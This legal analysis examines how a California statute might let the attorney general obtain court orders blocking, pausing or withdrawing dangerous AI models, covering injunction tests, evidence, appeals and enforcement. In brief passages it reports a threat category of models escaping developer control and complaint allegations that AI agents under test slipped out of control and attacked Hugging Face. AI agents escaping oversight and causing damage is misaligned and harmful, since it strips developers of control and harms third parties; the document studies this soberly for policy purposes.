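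The change is smaller than it appears. In July 2024, Anthropic made an exception for "imminent, catastrophic risks", which is close to the "near-term risk of catastrophic harm" in Politico's paraphrase of the October letter. "Near-term" may cover a longer period than "imminent", but in both cases the state could act early only against a very serious danger. The power that Anthropic criticized in August 2024 was much broader, because it applied to every requirement in the bill.

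In the August letter, Anthropic also suggested that more prescriptive regulation could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had better established its practices. The October letter, which came a little over two years later, seems consistent with that forecast, though the forecast concerned rules about safety practices and did not mention court orders.

Anthropic's view of outside reviewers has changed less. In August 2024 it named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, but worried that the state might instruct them poorly. The October letter's state-run fund for auditors would give the state a larger role than Anthropic wanted in July 2024, when it asked the legislature to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and create no new agency.

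SB 53 came between the two positions. In its September 2025 announcement *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It suggested a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. It did not suggest letting a court block a model. Other observers thought SB 53 had given up too much, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it.

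### Would Newsom's reasons for the veto still apply?

Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection applies less to the October letter, because the attorney general would act on evidence about a particular model's danger. But it would still apply in part if evaluators examined only the leading companies' models, because they could then miss a dangerous model from a small company. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, although that law also relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations, so he evidently does not consider such thresholds unacceptable in every law.

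Newsom also complained that SB 1047 imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions. A judge deciding whether to pause a model could consider how people use it, and could perhaps limit the order to dangerous uses. An order against the whole model would raise the same objection, because it would also stop people from using the model to summarize documents or write emails.

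Another reason for the veto was a lack of evidence. Newsom wanted regulation to follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and pointed to work that federal and state agencies were still doing on the risks. Anthropic's proposal fits that approach better, since an evaluator would have to test a model before the state went to court. There is also more evidence about the dangers than in 2024, including the incidents Newsom cited in his September 2026 executive order. It's less clear whether evaluators can reliably predict a catastrophe from tests of an unreleased model.

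Newsom was also worried about innovation. SB 1047 would have imposed its requirements on every developer of a covered model, however safe the model turned out to be. The proposed power to seek court orders would mostly affect the few models that evaluators found dangerous. However, the evaluations would take time and money, and a mistaken order could delay a useful product by months.

Newsom's veto message did not mention injunctions, free speech or the attorney general's role, so the veto is not evidence that he opposed letting a court stop a model. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any bill that is based on the October letter.

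## What would the attorney general have to prove?

What the attorney general would have to prove depends on a law that nobody has written yet. An injunction is a remedy, and a California court can grant one only if the plaintiff has an underlying legal claim, as a state appeal court held in *Shell Oil v. Richter* (1942). News accounts of the October letter describe when the attorney general could go to court, but not what claim the attorney general would bring or what a judge would have to find before blocking a model.

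The legislature could fill this gap by making it unlawful to release a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done. The attorney general would then have to prove a violation. The legislature could also leave the release lawful but tell courts to halt any model whose risk exceeds a stated level. California already has a gun law that works this way. Under section 18175 of the Penal Code, a judge can bar a person who has committed no crime from having guns. The judge needs clear and convincing evidence that the person poses a significant danger of injuring someone and that milder measures would not be enough. The October letter, as reported, seems closer to the gun law than to SB 1047, because the attorney general would have to show a danger but not necessarily any wrongdoing.

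Published commentary does not seem to have applied California's injunction rules to the October letter.

### California's two-part test

A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers how likely the state is to win at trial and whether the public would suffer more without the order than the developer would under it. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other, but the state must have at least some chance of winning.

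A government often has an advantage under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). Imperial County wanted to stop a waste company from taking in hazardous waste that, in the county's view, the company's land-use permit did not cover. The California Supreme Court set out how a judge should handle a government's request to stop violations of a law that expressly provides for injunctions:

1. The government has to show that it will probably win at trial.
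2. If it does, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
3. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms on each side and also considers how certain the government is to win.

The court reasoned that when a legislature authorizes injunctions against an activity, it has already decided that the activity seriously harms the public and that an injunction may be the best way to prevent that harm.

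*People v. Uber Technologies* (2020), the case over Uber and Lyft drivers, shows how much the presumption can help the state. It applied because AB 5 provided for injunctions and the state had shown that the companies were probably violating the law. The companies warned that many drivers would lose work. The appeal court gave little weight to the harm from ending a practice that was probably illegal, and saw serious public harm in denying so many workers the protections of employment. The injunction it upheld never took effect, because the courts had suspended it during the appeal and voters then exempted app-based drivers from AB 5.

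An AI developer could distinguish its case from Uber's. The presumption in *IT Corp.* applies when a government wants to stop a violation. If releasing a model is lawful until a judge forbids it, the developer has not violated anything, and its losses from a delay are not just the cost of obeying the law. The attorney general would respond that the court adopted the presumption because a legislature had identified a danger and authorized injunctions against it, as the legislature would have done here. A judge could reasonably accept either argument. Drafters could settle the point by prohibiting the release of models above the risk threshold, or by writing the presumption into the statute.

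Without a new statute, the attorney general could argue that the Unfair Competition Law supports the presumption, because section 17203 authorizes injunctions. But the presumption would apply only after the attorney general showed that the release was probably unlawful or unfair, which is the hardest part of such a case.

### The federal four-factor test

Federal courts use a stricter test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could harm whales and other marine mammals. The US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show all of the following:

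- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favors it
- the order is in the public interest

The lower courts had required a plaintiff with a strong case to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court rejected that rule as too lenient. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals, so it did not have to decide how likely the harm was.

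In federal court, a statute that authorizes injunctions changes very little by itself, whereas in a California court it gives the government a presumption in its favor. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, sought an order requiring Starbucks to rehire workers it had fired during a union drive in Memphis. A federal statute let courts grant temporary relief that they considered "just and proper", and the lower courts had read it as allowing an easier test for the agency. The Supreme Court rejected that reading and held that judges must apply the usual four factors unless Congress has clearly told them otherwise.

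The attorney general could probably stay in state court. A defendant can usually move a case to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it there, and a claim by the state under a California statute would not normally qualify, even if the developer planned to raise the First Amendment in its defense. The developer could, however, file its own federal lawsuit to stop the state from enforcing the statute. It would then have to meet the four-factor test for an injunction itself. If it argued that an order against releasing its model would restrict speech, a court could apply a much stricter test to the state.

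### The federal draft

The federal draft gives the fullest picture of the standard that Anthropic has in mind, though Anthropic wrote it for Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, relays Politico's account of when the government could block a model's release or use:

- the risk is foreseeable and imminent
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
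- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control

The amounts match those in SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a developer has to assess and describe. Under SB 53, the risk has to be "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's federal draft used the same amounts to limit when a court could act, and it required the risk to be imminent. A developer could therefore have to report a risk in California that would not justify an order under the federal draft.

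The published accounts do not define "imminent". Courts have interpreted the word in other safety laws, sometimes broadly. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, the US Supreme Court said that under a federal waste law the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. On that reading, a model that could already help someone make a pathogen might be an imminent danger even if the person needed six months to finish. A developer would argue for a narrower meaning that required the attack itself to be close.

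According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the procedure would start with evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Because the deadline would run from completion, an evaluator who noticed the danger halfway through a month of testing apparently could wait until the end to report it. A developer might also be able to release a new model between evaluations.

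Commerce would then have to take its evidence to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make a detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had said, for why the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

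The words "without deference" may have only a limited effect, because judges normally decide the facts independently when a government agency sues a company. But judges sometimes give extra weight to an agency's expertise, as the Supreme Court did with the Navy's in *Winter*, and the federal draft would rule that out. California's attorney general has no special expertise in AI and would probably not get such deference anyway. Losing deference to the evaluator would hurt the state more, since the evaluator would be the party that had tested the model.

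In June Anthropic had described an approach that would have made the government's case easier to prove. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals, offered several options for blocking unsafe models (Anthropic, 2026). Under one, an agency could act if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation had found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with the model's safeguards in place. It could also act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. As a check on this power, Anthropic suggested that the agency might be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

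Under that approach, the government would mainly have to prove that the evaluator had made the finding, whereas under the federal draft it would have to prove the danger itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said the federal draft represented the framework's proposals, but the two differ considerably on this point. The accounts of the October letter are consistent with either version. The attorney general would act after an evaluator's report, but it is unclear whether the judge would have to agree with the report or only confirm that the evaluator reached its conclusion properly.

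### Objections to the federal draft

Most of the criticism came within a few days of the leak and concerned the federal draft, not the October letter, which was not yet public. The objection most relevant to a court case came from Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and is now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode. Hashim reports Calvin's point that the federal draft required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from failing to block it.

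A federal judge might still consider the harm the plaintiff would suffer without an order and the public interest. Both are among the usual four factors, and after *Starbucks* a court would hesitate to conclude that Congress had removed them without clearly saying so. However, a developer could argue that Congress had listed the only harm it wanted courts to weigh. The same wording would be a bigger setback for the state in California, where a judge starts by presuming, under *IT Corp.*, that the public's harm is greater than the defendant's. A California statute that copied this part of the federal draft could therefore leave the attorney general worse off than one that simply authorized injunctions.

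Calvin also argued that the federal draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model, partly because of a clause to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators, who would not need a license and could certify themselves, would end up competing to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If so, few of them would report an imminent risk, and the 72-hour deadline would be of little use. Commerce could in principle bring a case without a report, but it would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

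Hashim added that the system would be hard to improve. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could fix a test that proved too weak. The criticism seems fair, but it is less serious for California, which is due to publish criteria for verification organizations by May 2027.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics that weekend. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which disputes it point by point. Cimino wrote that the aim was to let Commerce, backed by an evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". He thought courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against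 abuse. But he agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never used the power when needed. He also noted that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls.

Cimino wanted courts to act on dangerous AI models as quickly as they can on urgent workplace or chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, rejected the comparison because those are ordinary dangers, where it makes sense to weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to take a model down first, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

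The comparison also works against the federal draft in a way neither of them mentioned. Cimino did not name the chemical law he meant, but it was probably section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency go to court over an imminently hazardous chemical. Since 2016 Congress has defined such a chemical by its risk, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". A judge deciding whether a chemical meets that definition therefore cannot consider what the manufacturer would lose, whereas the federal draft would require the judge to consider the AI developer's losses.

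Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz agreed that they were too high and argued that the politics had changed, because people could now judge the thresholds against real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was serious enough for Newsom to single it out, but nobody has suggested that it killed anyone or did $1 billion in damage. To get an order after such an incident, the government would have to persuade a judge that the same model might do something far worse.

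One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic was that the federal draft seemed to create "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later accepted that this and two other items on Calvin's list could have been handled better, but defended the company's overall record. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic's views on federal law had therefore moved beyond the draft within weeks, so the draft is a better guide to what the company meant in October than to what it would support now.

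### A 2% chance of $20 billion in damage

The tests can lead to different results in the same case. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new model, if released, has a 2% chance of enabling a cyberattack within three months that does $20 billion in damage. A three-month delay would let the developer fix the weakness but cost the developer and its customers $300 million.

The expected loss from releasing the model, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, is 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million. That is $100 million more than the delay would cost. If courts ordered delays in 50 cases like this, the delays would cost $15 billion and prevent, on average, one $20 billion attack.

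Under the federal four-factor test, the government would probably lose. It has to show that irreparable harm is likely, and a 2% chance is only a possibility. The government could argue that the risk is itself the harm, and that everyone is certain to be exposed to it. Federal courts have sometimes let people sue over an increased risk, but it would be a stretch to treat a 2% risk as likely irreparable harm.

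In California, the result would depend on the statute. If the legislature had authorized an injunction against any model that posed a "near-term risk of catastrophic harm", the attorney general would have to show that this risk probably existed, not that the attack would probably happen. A judge who accepted the 2% estimate would still have to decide whether 2% was enough. If it was, and if the *IT Corp.* presumption applied, the developer would have to show that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm. It could argue that it would never recover the $300 million from the state. The judge would then compare the harms and could still grant the injunction, especially if the state's legal case was strong. Under nuisance law, the attorney general would probably lose, because the harm itself has to be probable.

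The risk would meet the federal draft's requirements for size and source. It would count as imminent if a court found that three months was soon enough and a 2% chance was high enough. The judge would then have to consider the order's $300 million cost, but the statute would not mention the $400 million on the other side. That omission illustrates Calvin's objection.

If the aim is to minimize losses, requiring likely harm gives the wrong result here, because courts would consider probability before size. A 60% chance of $600 million in damage has a smaller expected loss, $360 million, but easily counts as likely. Under the federal draft, that risk would fail on size instead, since $600 million is below the threshold. If courts also read "imminent" as requiring the disaster to be likely, the government could block only models that were probably about to cause a catastrophe, which developers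 would rarely want to release anyway.

Courts have treated small chances of large harms differently when a statute allowed it. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline under a law that covered emissions that "will endanger" public health. It held that a less likely harm could still count as a danger if it was more severe. The court was reviewing a regulation rather than a request for an injunction, but California's drafters could borrow the idea by telling judges to consider a harm's severity as well as its likelihood.

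Expected loss has its own problems as a legal test. In this example, the order's expected benefit equals its cost at a probability of 1.5%, so an estimate of 1% instead of 2% would reverse the answer. Probably no one can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely. The calculation also assumes that the delay removes the whole risk. If it removed only half, the order would prevent $200 million in expected losses and cost $300 million. An official could also justify almost any order by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. For example, a 0.01% chance of $10 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion. A statute could address this by setting a minimum probability well below 50%, or by requiring a "substantial" risk and leaving judges to decide what that means.

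A judge would also have to allow for the chance that the state was wrong about the law. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the federal judge Richard Posner proposed a formula under which a court should grant a preliminary injunction if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it. If Hp were $400 million and Hd were $300 million, the state would need about a 43% chance of winning. The formula was controversial among judges even before *Winter*, and California courts don't require a formula, but it shows that the strength of the legal case is separate from the probability of an attack.

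### How a judge would weigh the evidence

In an ordinary civil trial in California, the plaintiff has to prove each necessary fact by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the fact is more likely true than not. If the statute set the minimum risk at 1%, the attorney general in the example would have to prove that the chance of a cyberattack was probably at least 1%, not that an attack was more likely than not. The legislature could set a higher standard of proof, such as the "clear and convincing evidence" it required in the gun law. It is unclear from the news accounts which standard Anthropic had in mind.

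Judges decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction mainly from sworn written statements, called declarations. The evaluator's report would probably not be enough by itself, because a written report by someone who does not testify is hearsay. The attorney general would therefore want the people who ran the tests to describe them in declarations. The developer would submit declarations from its own researchers, who would know the model much better and might have run many more tests.

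The two sides could easily agree about the test results and disagree about what they meant. An evaluator might show that the model found serious flaws in hospital software in laboratory tests, while the developer argued that its filters would stop customers from using the model that way. Cimino's phrase "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" suggests that the government should have to prove both parts. If so, testing a model with its safeguards turned off would establish only that it had dangerous capabilities. The attorney general would also need evidence that attackers could get past the safeguards, and perhaps that they would gain something they could not already get from other models.

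The developer would probably ask the judge to exclude some of the state's evidence. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental implant company sued a university over a failed clinical trial, and the company's expert estimated its lost profits by comparing it with the industry's largest firms. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate as speculative. An evaluator who inferred a 2% chance of a $20 billion attack from a few laboratory tests would face a similar objection. A clearly explained range would be easier to defend than a single figure, but it could include values below the statute's threshold.

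A developer could also challenge the field of evaluation as a whole, quoting Anthropic's statement in its June framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Even a judge who thought evaluations had some value would probably want to know how much access the evaluators had, whether someone else could repeat their tests, and how well similar tests had predicted real incidents. The judge could appoint a neutral expert under section 730 of the Evidence Code, but finding a qualified person with no ties to a leading AI company could take longer than an emergency allows.

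Who pays the evaluator would affect the weight of the findings. If the developer pays, as the federal draft would permit, a report that the model is dangerous is especially persuasive because the evaluator had a reason not to write it. A favorable report is less persuasive, but the developer would still offer it as evidence, and the attorney general might have nothing comparable to rebut it. Mowshowitz worried that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. The state-run fund in the October letter would reduce this problem if the developer also could not choose the evaluator.

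Much of the evidence would be confidential. Test results could reveal a developer's trade secrets or explain how to make a pathogen. California court records are normally open to the public, and a judge can seal them only after finding that an overriding interest requires it and that nothing less restrictive would work. Keeping instructions for making a pathogen secret would clearly qualify as an overriding interest, but a developer's wish to avoid bad publicity would not. The public would therefore probably learn at least that the state considered the model dangerous.

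Even if the evidence were sealed from the public, the developer would normally be entitled to see it, though access might be limited to its lawyers and a few experts. This could be a problem if the attorney general relied on a tip from an employee, or on intelligence about a group that planned to use the model. A judge would be reluctant to block a product based on evidence its maker could not challenge. The statute would also have to let evaluators share their findings with the attorney general and the court. Anthropic's framework proposes barring evaluators from disclosing confidential information, so without an exception, a developer could argue that an evaluator, the state's best witness, was not allowed to testify.

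The attorney general's strongest evidence might come from the developer. A company's own statements are admissible against it despite the hearsay rule, and the October letter's proposal would require large developers to publish regular risk reports. If a developer reported that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it could hardly call the same claim speculative in court. Developers would know this, and their lawyers might advise them to describe the risks more vaguely.

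## What could the order stop, and how long would it last?

A judge who agreed to block a model would have to specify in the order exactly what the developer must stop doing. According to Politico's account of the October letter, the order could cover the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. No commentator seems to have applied California's procedural rules to these three activities, so this section has to rely on general law.

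A ban on release would be the easiest order to write and check, and it would normally stay in force if the developer appealed. An order requiring the developer to do something, such as add safeguards, would normally have no effect until the appeal was over. Neither order would achieve much if people had already downloaded the model.

### Identifying the model

A court can punish a company for contempt only if the order was clear enough that the company didn't have to guess what it meant. The terms don't have to be perfectly precise. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld a ban on gang members "annoying" or "harassing" the residents of a San Jose neighborhood, because the context made the words clear enough. An order also can't be broader than the harm requires.

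An order to stop "dangerous development" would probably be too vague. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. Complaints often use such general terms, but if the state won, the judge would have to turn them into specific limits on OpenAI's conduct.

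An order against a single model would also have to identify it, and a product name would not be enough because the developer could rename the model. The order could instead refer to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But even slight further training changes the weights, so the order would have to cover later versions made from them too.

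### Release, internal use and further work

"Release" could mean a public app, paid access for other companies, a trial for selected customers, or publication of the weights. A clear order might bar the developer from giving anyone outside the company, except evaluators, access to the model or its weights.

If only some uses were dangerous, the judge might have to limit the order to those. A private lawsuit against OpenAI in a California court shows how hard such an order is to word. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff wants the court to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy and to require safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs. It is unclear when a sympathetic conversation becomes therapy, or how well the safeguards would have to work. In the pathogen example, the judge could avoid some of this uncertainty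 by specifying a test the model had to pass.

An order against internal use would have to address testing, because a developer can hardly fix a model without running it. SB 1047 would have allowed internal use for training and evaluation. However, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it experiments with its models. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 AI agents were involved. A general exception for testing would therefore permit the activity that allegedly caused the damage. A judge could instead allow only tests that are run on computers with no internet connection and watched by staff who could stop them.

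Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that keeping a model from the public does not make it safe, because it could still leak to adversaries or be misused inside the company. Toner preferred regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter, to checks that might be rushed before a launch. Toner made these comments in June, during the dispute over federal restrictions on Anthropic's models, and they did not concern the October letter.

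An order against further work would be the hardest to limit. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also further work, so a complete ban could stop the developer from fixing the problem. The judge could forbid any training that changed the weights unless the court had approved it. Extending the ban to future models that used the same research would probably be too broad, unless the state showed that those models would also be dangerous.

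### Checking that the developer obeys

Outsiders would notice if a developer released a banned model under its own name, but would be much less likely to notice if its engineers kept using the model internally. A judge could require sworn statements from executives and records of who ran the model, and could appoint a referee to investigate disputed facts. The safety auditors that Anthropic wants inside leading companies could also check for internal use, if the statute let them report to the court.

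The OpenAI case suggests that relying on the company's own reports would be risky. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

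A developer might not know that it was violating an order. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. To punish a company for contempt, a court generally has to find that the company knew about the order, could have obeyed it and willfully did not. A ban on connecting a model to the internet would therefore be easier to enforce if the order also required the developer to monitor the model.

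Existing penalties for violating an injunction are small. Under section 1218 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the usual maximum for contempt is a $1,000 fine and five days in jail. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can add a civil penalty of $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. If the court counted one violation per day, a year of violations would cost about $2.2 million, which a large developer could easily afford. A new statute would probably need higher penalties.

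### From the first hearing to trial

Suppose again that an evaluator warns the attorney general on a Monday about a model due for release on Friday. Under section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the attorney general could seek a temporary restraining order with sworn evidence that great or irreparable injury would occur before a normal hearing. The state would usually have to notify the developer by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing on the order, so notice on Tuesday morning would allow a hearing on Wednesday.

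A judge can waive notice for a good reason, such as a risk that the developer might publish the weights early if warned. Few judges would probably waive it when a large company could have lawyers in court within a day. A developer would get more warning than some fear federal officials would give. After the June restrictions, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned developers that their flagship products could be suspended with little notice.

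If the judge issued a restraining order without full notice, the judge would have to hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 days for good cause. The developer could insist on one postponement, normally of at least 15 days, but the restraining order would stay in force in the meantime. A preliminary injunction would last until trial unless the judge set an earlier end date.

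### What happens on appeal

Either side could immediately appeal a decision to grant or refuse a preliminary injunction. Appeals often take a year or more, so it matters whether the order applies in the meantime. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 916* (Public.Law), an appeal generally stays, or suspends, enforcement of the order. Since 1857, however, California courts have held that this automatic stay does not apply to orders that only forbid something.

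The California Supreme Court explained the distinction in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (Kruger, 2021). If an appeal suspended a ban, the defendant could do irreversible damage before the higher court ruled, whereas if an order to act took effect immediately, the defendant might have to make changes that the higher court later found unnecessary. In that case, a trial judge had ordered a county board to remove a member it had appointed and seat someone chosen by the governor. The Supreme Court held that this was an order to act, so the appeal suspended it.

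An order not to launch a model would clearly be a ban, because the developer could comply by doing nothing. It would stay in force during the appeal.

It is less clear whether the order could require a company to withdraw a model that customers already use. None of the three targets in Politico's account expressly covers withdrawal, although an order to "pause" the model could include it. Axios reports that Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to reverse a model's deployment as well as block it.

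The attorney general would argue that the order only told the developer to stop offering the model. In *United Railroads v. Superior Court* (1916), a company said San Francisco was running more streetcars on its tracks than their agreement allowed. The California Supreme Court treated an order to stop as a ban, even though the city was already running the cars. An order can also remain a ban when obeying it requires small steps. In *People v. Mobile Magic Sales* (1979), a company told not to display mobile homes for sale had to remove the ones on display, but the order was still a ban. Disconnecting a model from its servers seems similar.

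The developer could cite *Feinberg v. One Doe Co.* (1939), in which the court held that telling a clothing manufacturer to stop employing a worker was in effect an order to fire her. In *Paramount Pictures v. Davis* (1964), the court treated an order for the actress Bette Davis to film another day for Paramount as an order to act, partly because it would have made her break a contract with someone else. A developer could also argue that withdrawing its model would break its contracts with customers.

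The attorney general probably has the better argument. Kruger distinguished orders that prevent future harm from orders that undo a past violation, and withdrawing a model would mainly prevent future harm. But in *United Railroads* the court compared the order with the last uncontested state of affairs, which was the one before the city started running the extra cars. If a model had been on sale lawfully for six months before the attorney general objected, the developer could argue that the last uncontested state of affairs included the model. The state would have a stronger case if it objected promptly, or if the statute made the release unlawful.

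The table shows how an appeal would probably affect different orders, as an application of these general rules.

| Order | Probable type | During an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Do not launch the model | Ban | In force |
| Stop training the model | Probably a ban | Probably in force |
| Stop using the model inside the company | Probably a ban | Probably in force |
| Withdraw the model from customers | Probably a ban, but open to dispute | Probably in force |
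| Add safeguards to a model in use | Order to act | Suspended |
| Delete the weights | Order to act | Suspended |

An order can forbid some actions and require others, and an appeal then suspends only the parts that require action. This creates a problem for the narrower measures that Anthropic prefers. If a judge ordered a developer to add a filter, an appeal would suspend the order, whereas a ban on the whole model would remain in force. The judge could reduce the problem by forbidding the developer to launch the model without the filter, an order the developer could obey by not launching.

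### When courts or legislators can change the rule

A court can still suspend a ban during an appeal. *Code of Civil Procedure section 918* gives trial judges this power, and *Code of Civil Procedure section 923* preserves a similar power for appeal courts (both on Public.Law). An appeal court considers whether the case raises difficult legal questions and whether the defendant would otherwise permanently lose the benefit of winning. A developer could argue that its model would be obsolete by the time it won.

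In the Uber and Lyft case, the appeal court suspended the injunction ten days after the trial judge granted it. As conditions, the companies had to accept a faster appeal, and their chief executives had to swear that they had plans to comply if they lost. The court ruled on the appeal about ten weeks after the injunction. A court could impose similar conditions on an AI developer, such as limiting the model to existing customers.

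Courts have much less freedom to put a suspended order back into force. Kruger noted that California law does not seem to give them a general power to lift an automatic stay, even one that is unfair to the side that won, and suggested that the legislature might reconsider the rule. Federal judges, by contrast, decide case by case whether to suspend either type of order. Under Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 917.9*, a California judge can sometimes require a bond before an order to act is suspended, but a large developer could probably afford one.

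The legislature has made exceptions for other dangers. Under *Code of Civil Procedure section 917.15* (Public.Law), an appeal does not suspend certain orders to clean up hazardous substances. Another exception, in *Code of Civil Procedure section 917.10* (Public.Law), took effect in January 2026. It keeps orders in some voting-rights cases in force during an appeal unless the trial judge decides otherwise, though an appeal court can still suspend them. With a similar clause in an AI statute, a judge could require safeguards that stay in force during an appeal, without having to ban the whole model.

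### Models that people have already downloaded

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off access to it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, change it or pass it on. A court could order the developer to remove its official copy and stop releasing updates, but that would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

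The order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly helped it disobey, but generally not people who had downloaded the weights independently. The attorney general would have to sue those people separately, and many would be unknown or abroad. A website hosting copies would be easier to find, but removing its copies would not affect copies elsewhere.

California courts dealt with a similar problem in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). An appeal court reversed a preliminary injunction that a trade group had won against a man who posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, partly because the program had spread so widely that the information in it was probably no longer secret. A dangerous model differs from a trade secret because each additional user may add to the danger. The largest models also need expensive hardware to run, so closing the developer's own service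 could still keep many amateurs from using one.

The timing of an order matters most for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. If an appeal court suspended a ban for even a day, the developer could publish the weights before the attorney general could respond, and the attorney general would then gain little by winning the appeal. The court could avoid this by letting the developer offer the model through its own servers but not publish the weights.

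### Getting the order lifted

A developer could ask the judge to lift or change the order without waiting for a trial or an appeal. Section 533 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows this if the facts have materially changed, the law has changed, or doing so would serve "the ends of justice".

The developer's best evidence would probably be a new evaluation showing that it had fixed the problem. The developer could also show that outsiders had reduced the danger, for example by repairing software flaws that the model could exploit. If equally dangerous models had become freely available, the developer could argue that the order no longer protected anyone, though that argument would be weaker if its own model was easier to use or more capable.

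An order against further training could make such evidence difficult to produce, so the judge would need to allow repairs. The judge could also say in advance which tests the model would have to pass, though the court should make the final decision, not the evaluator.

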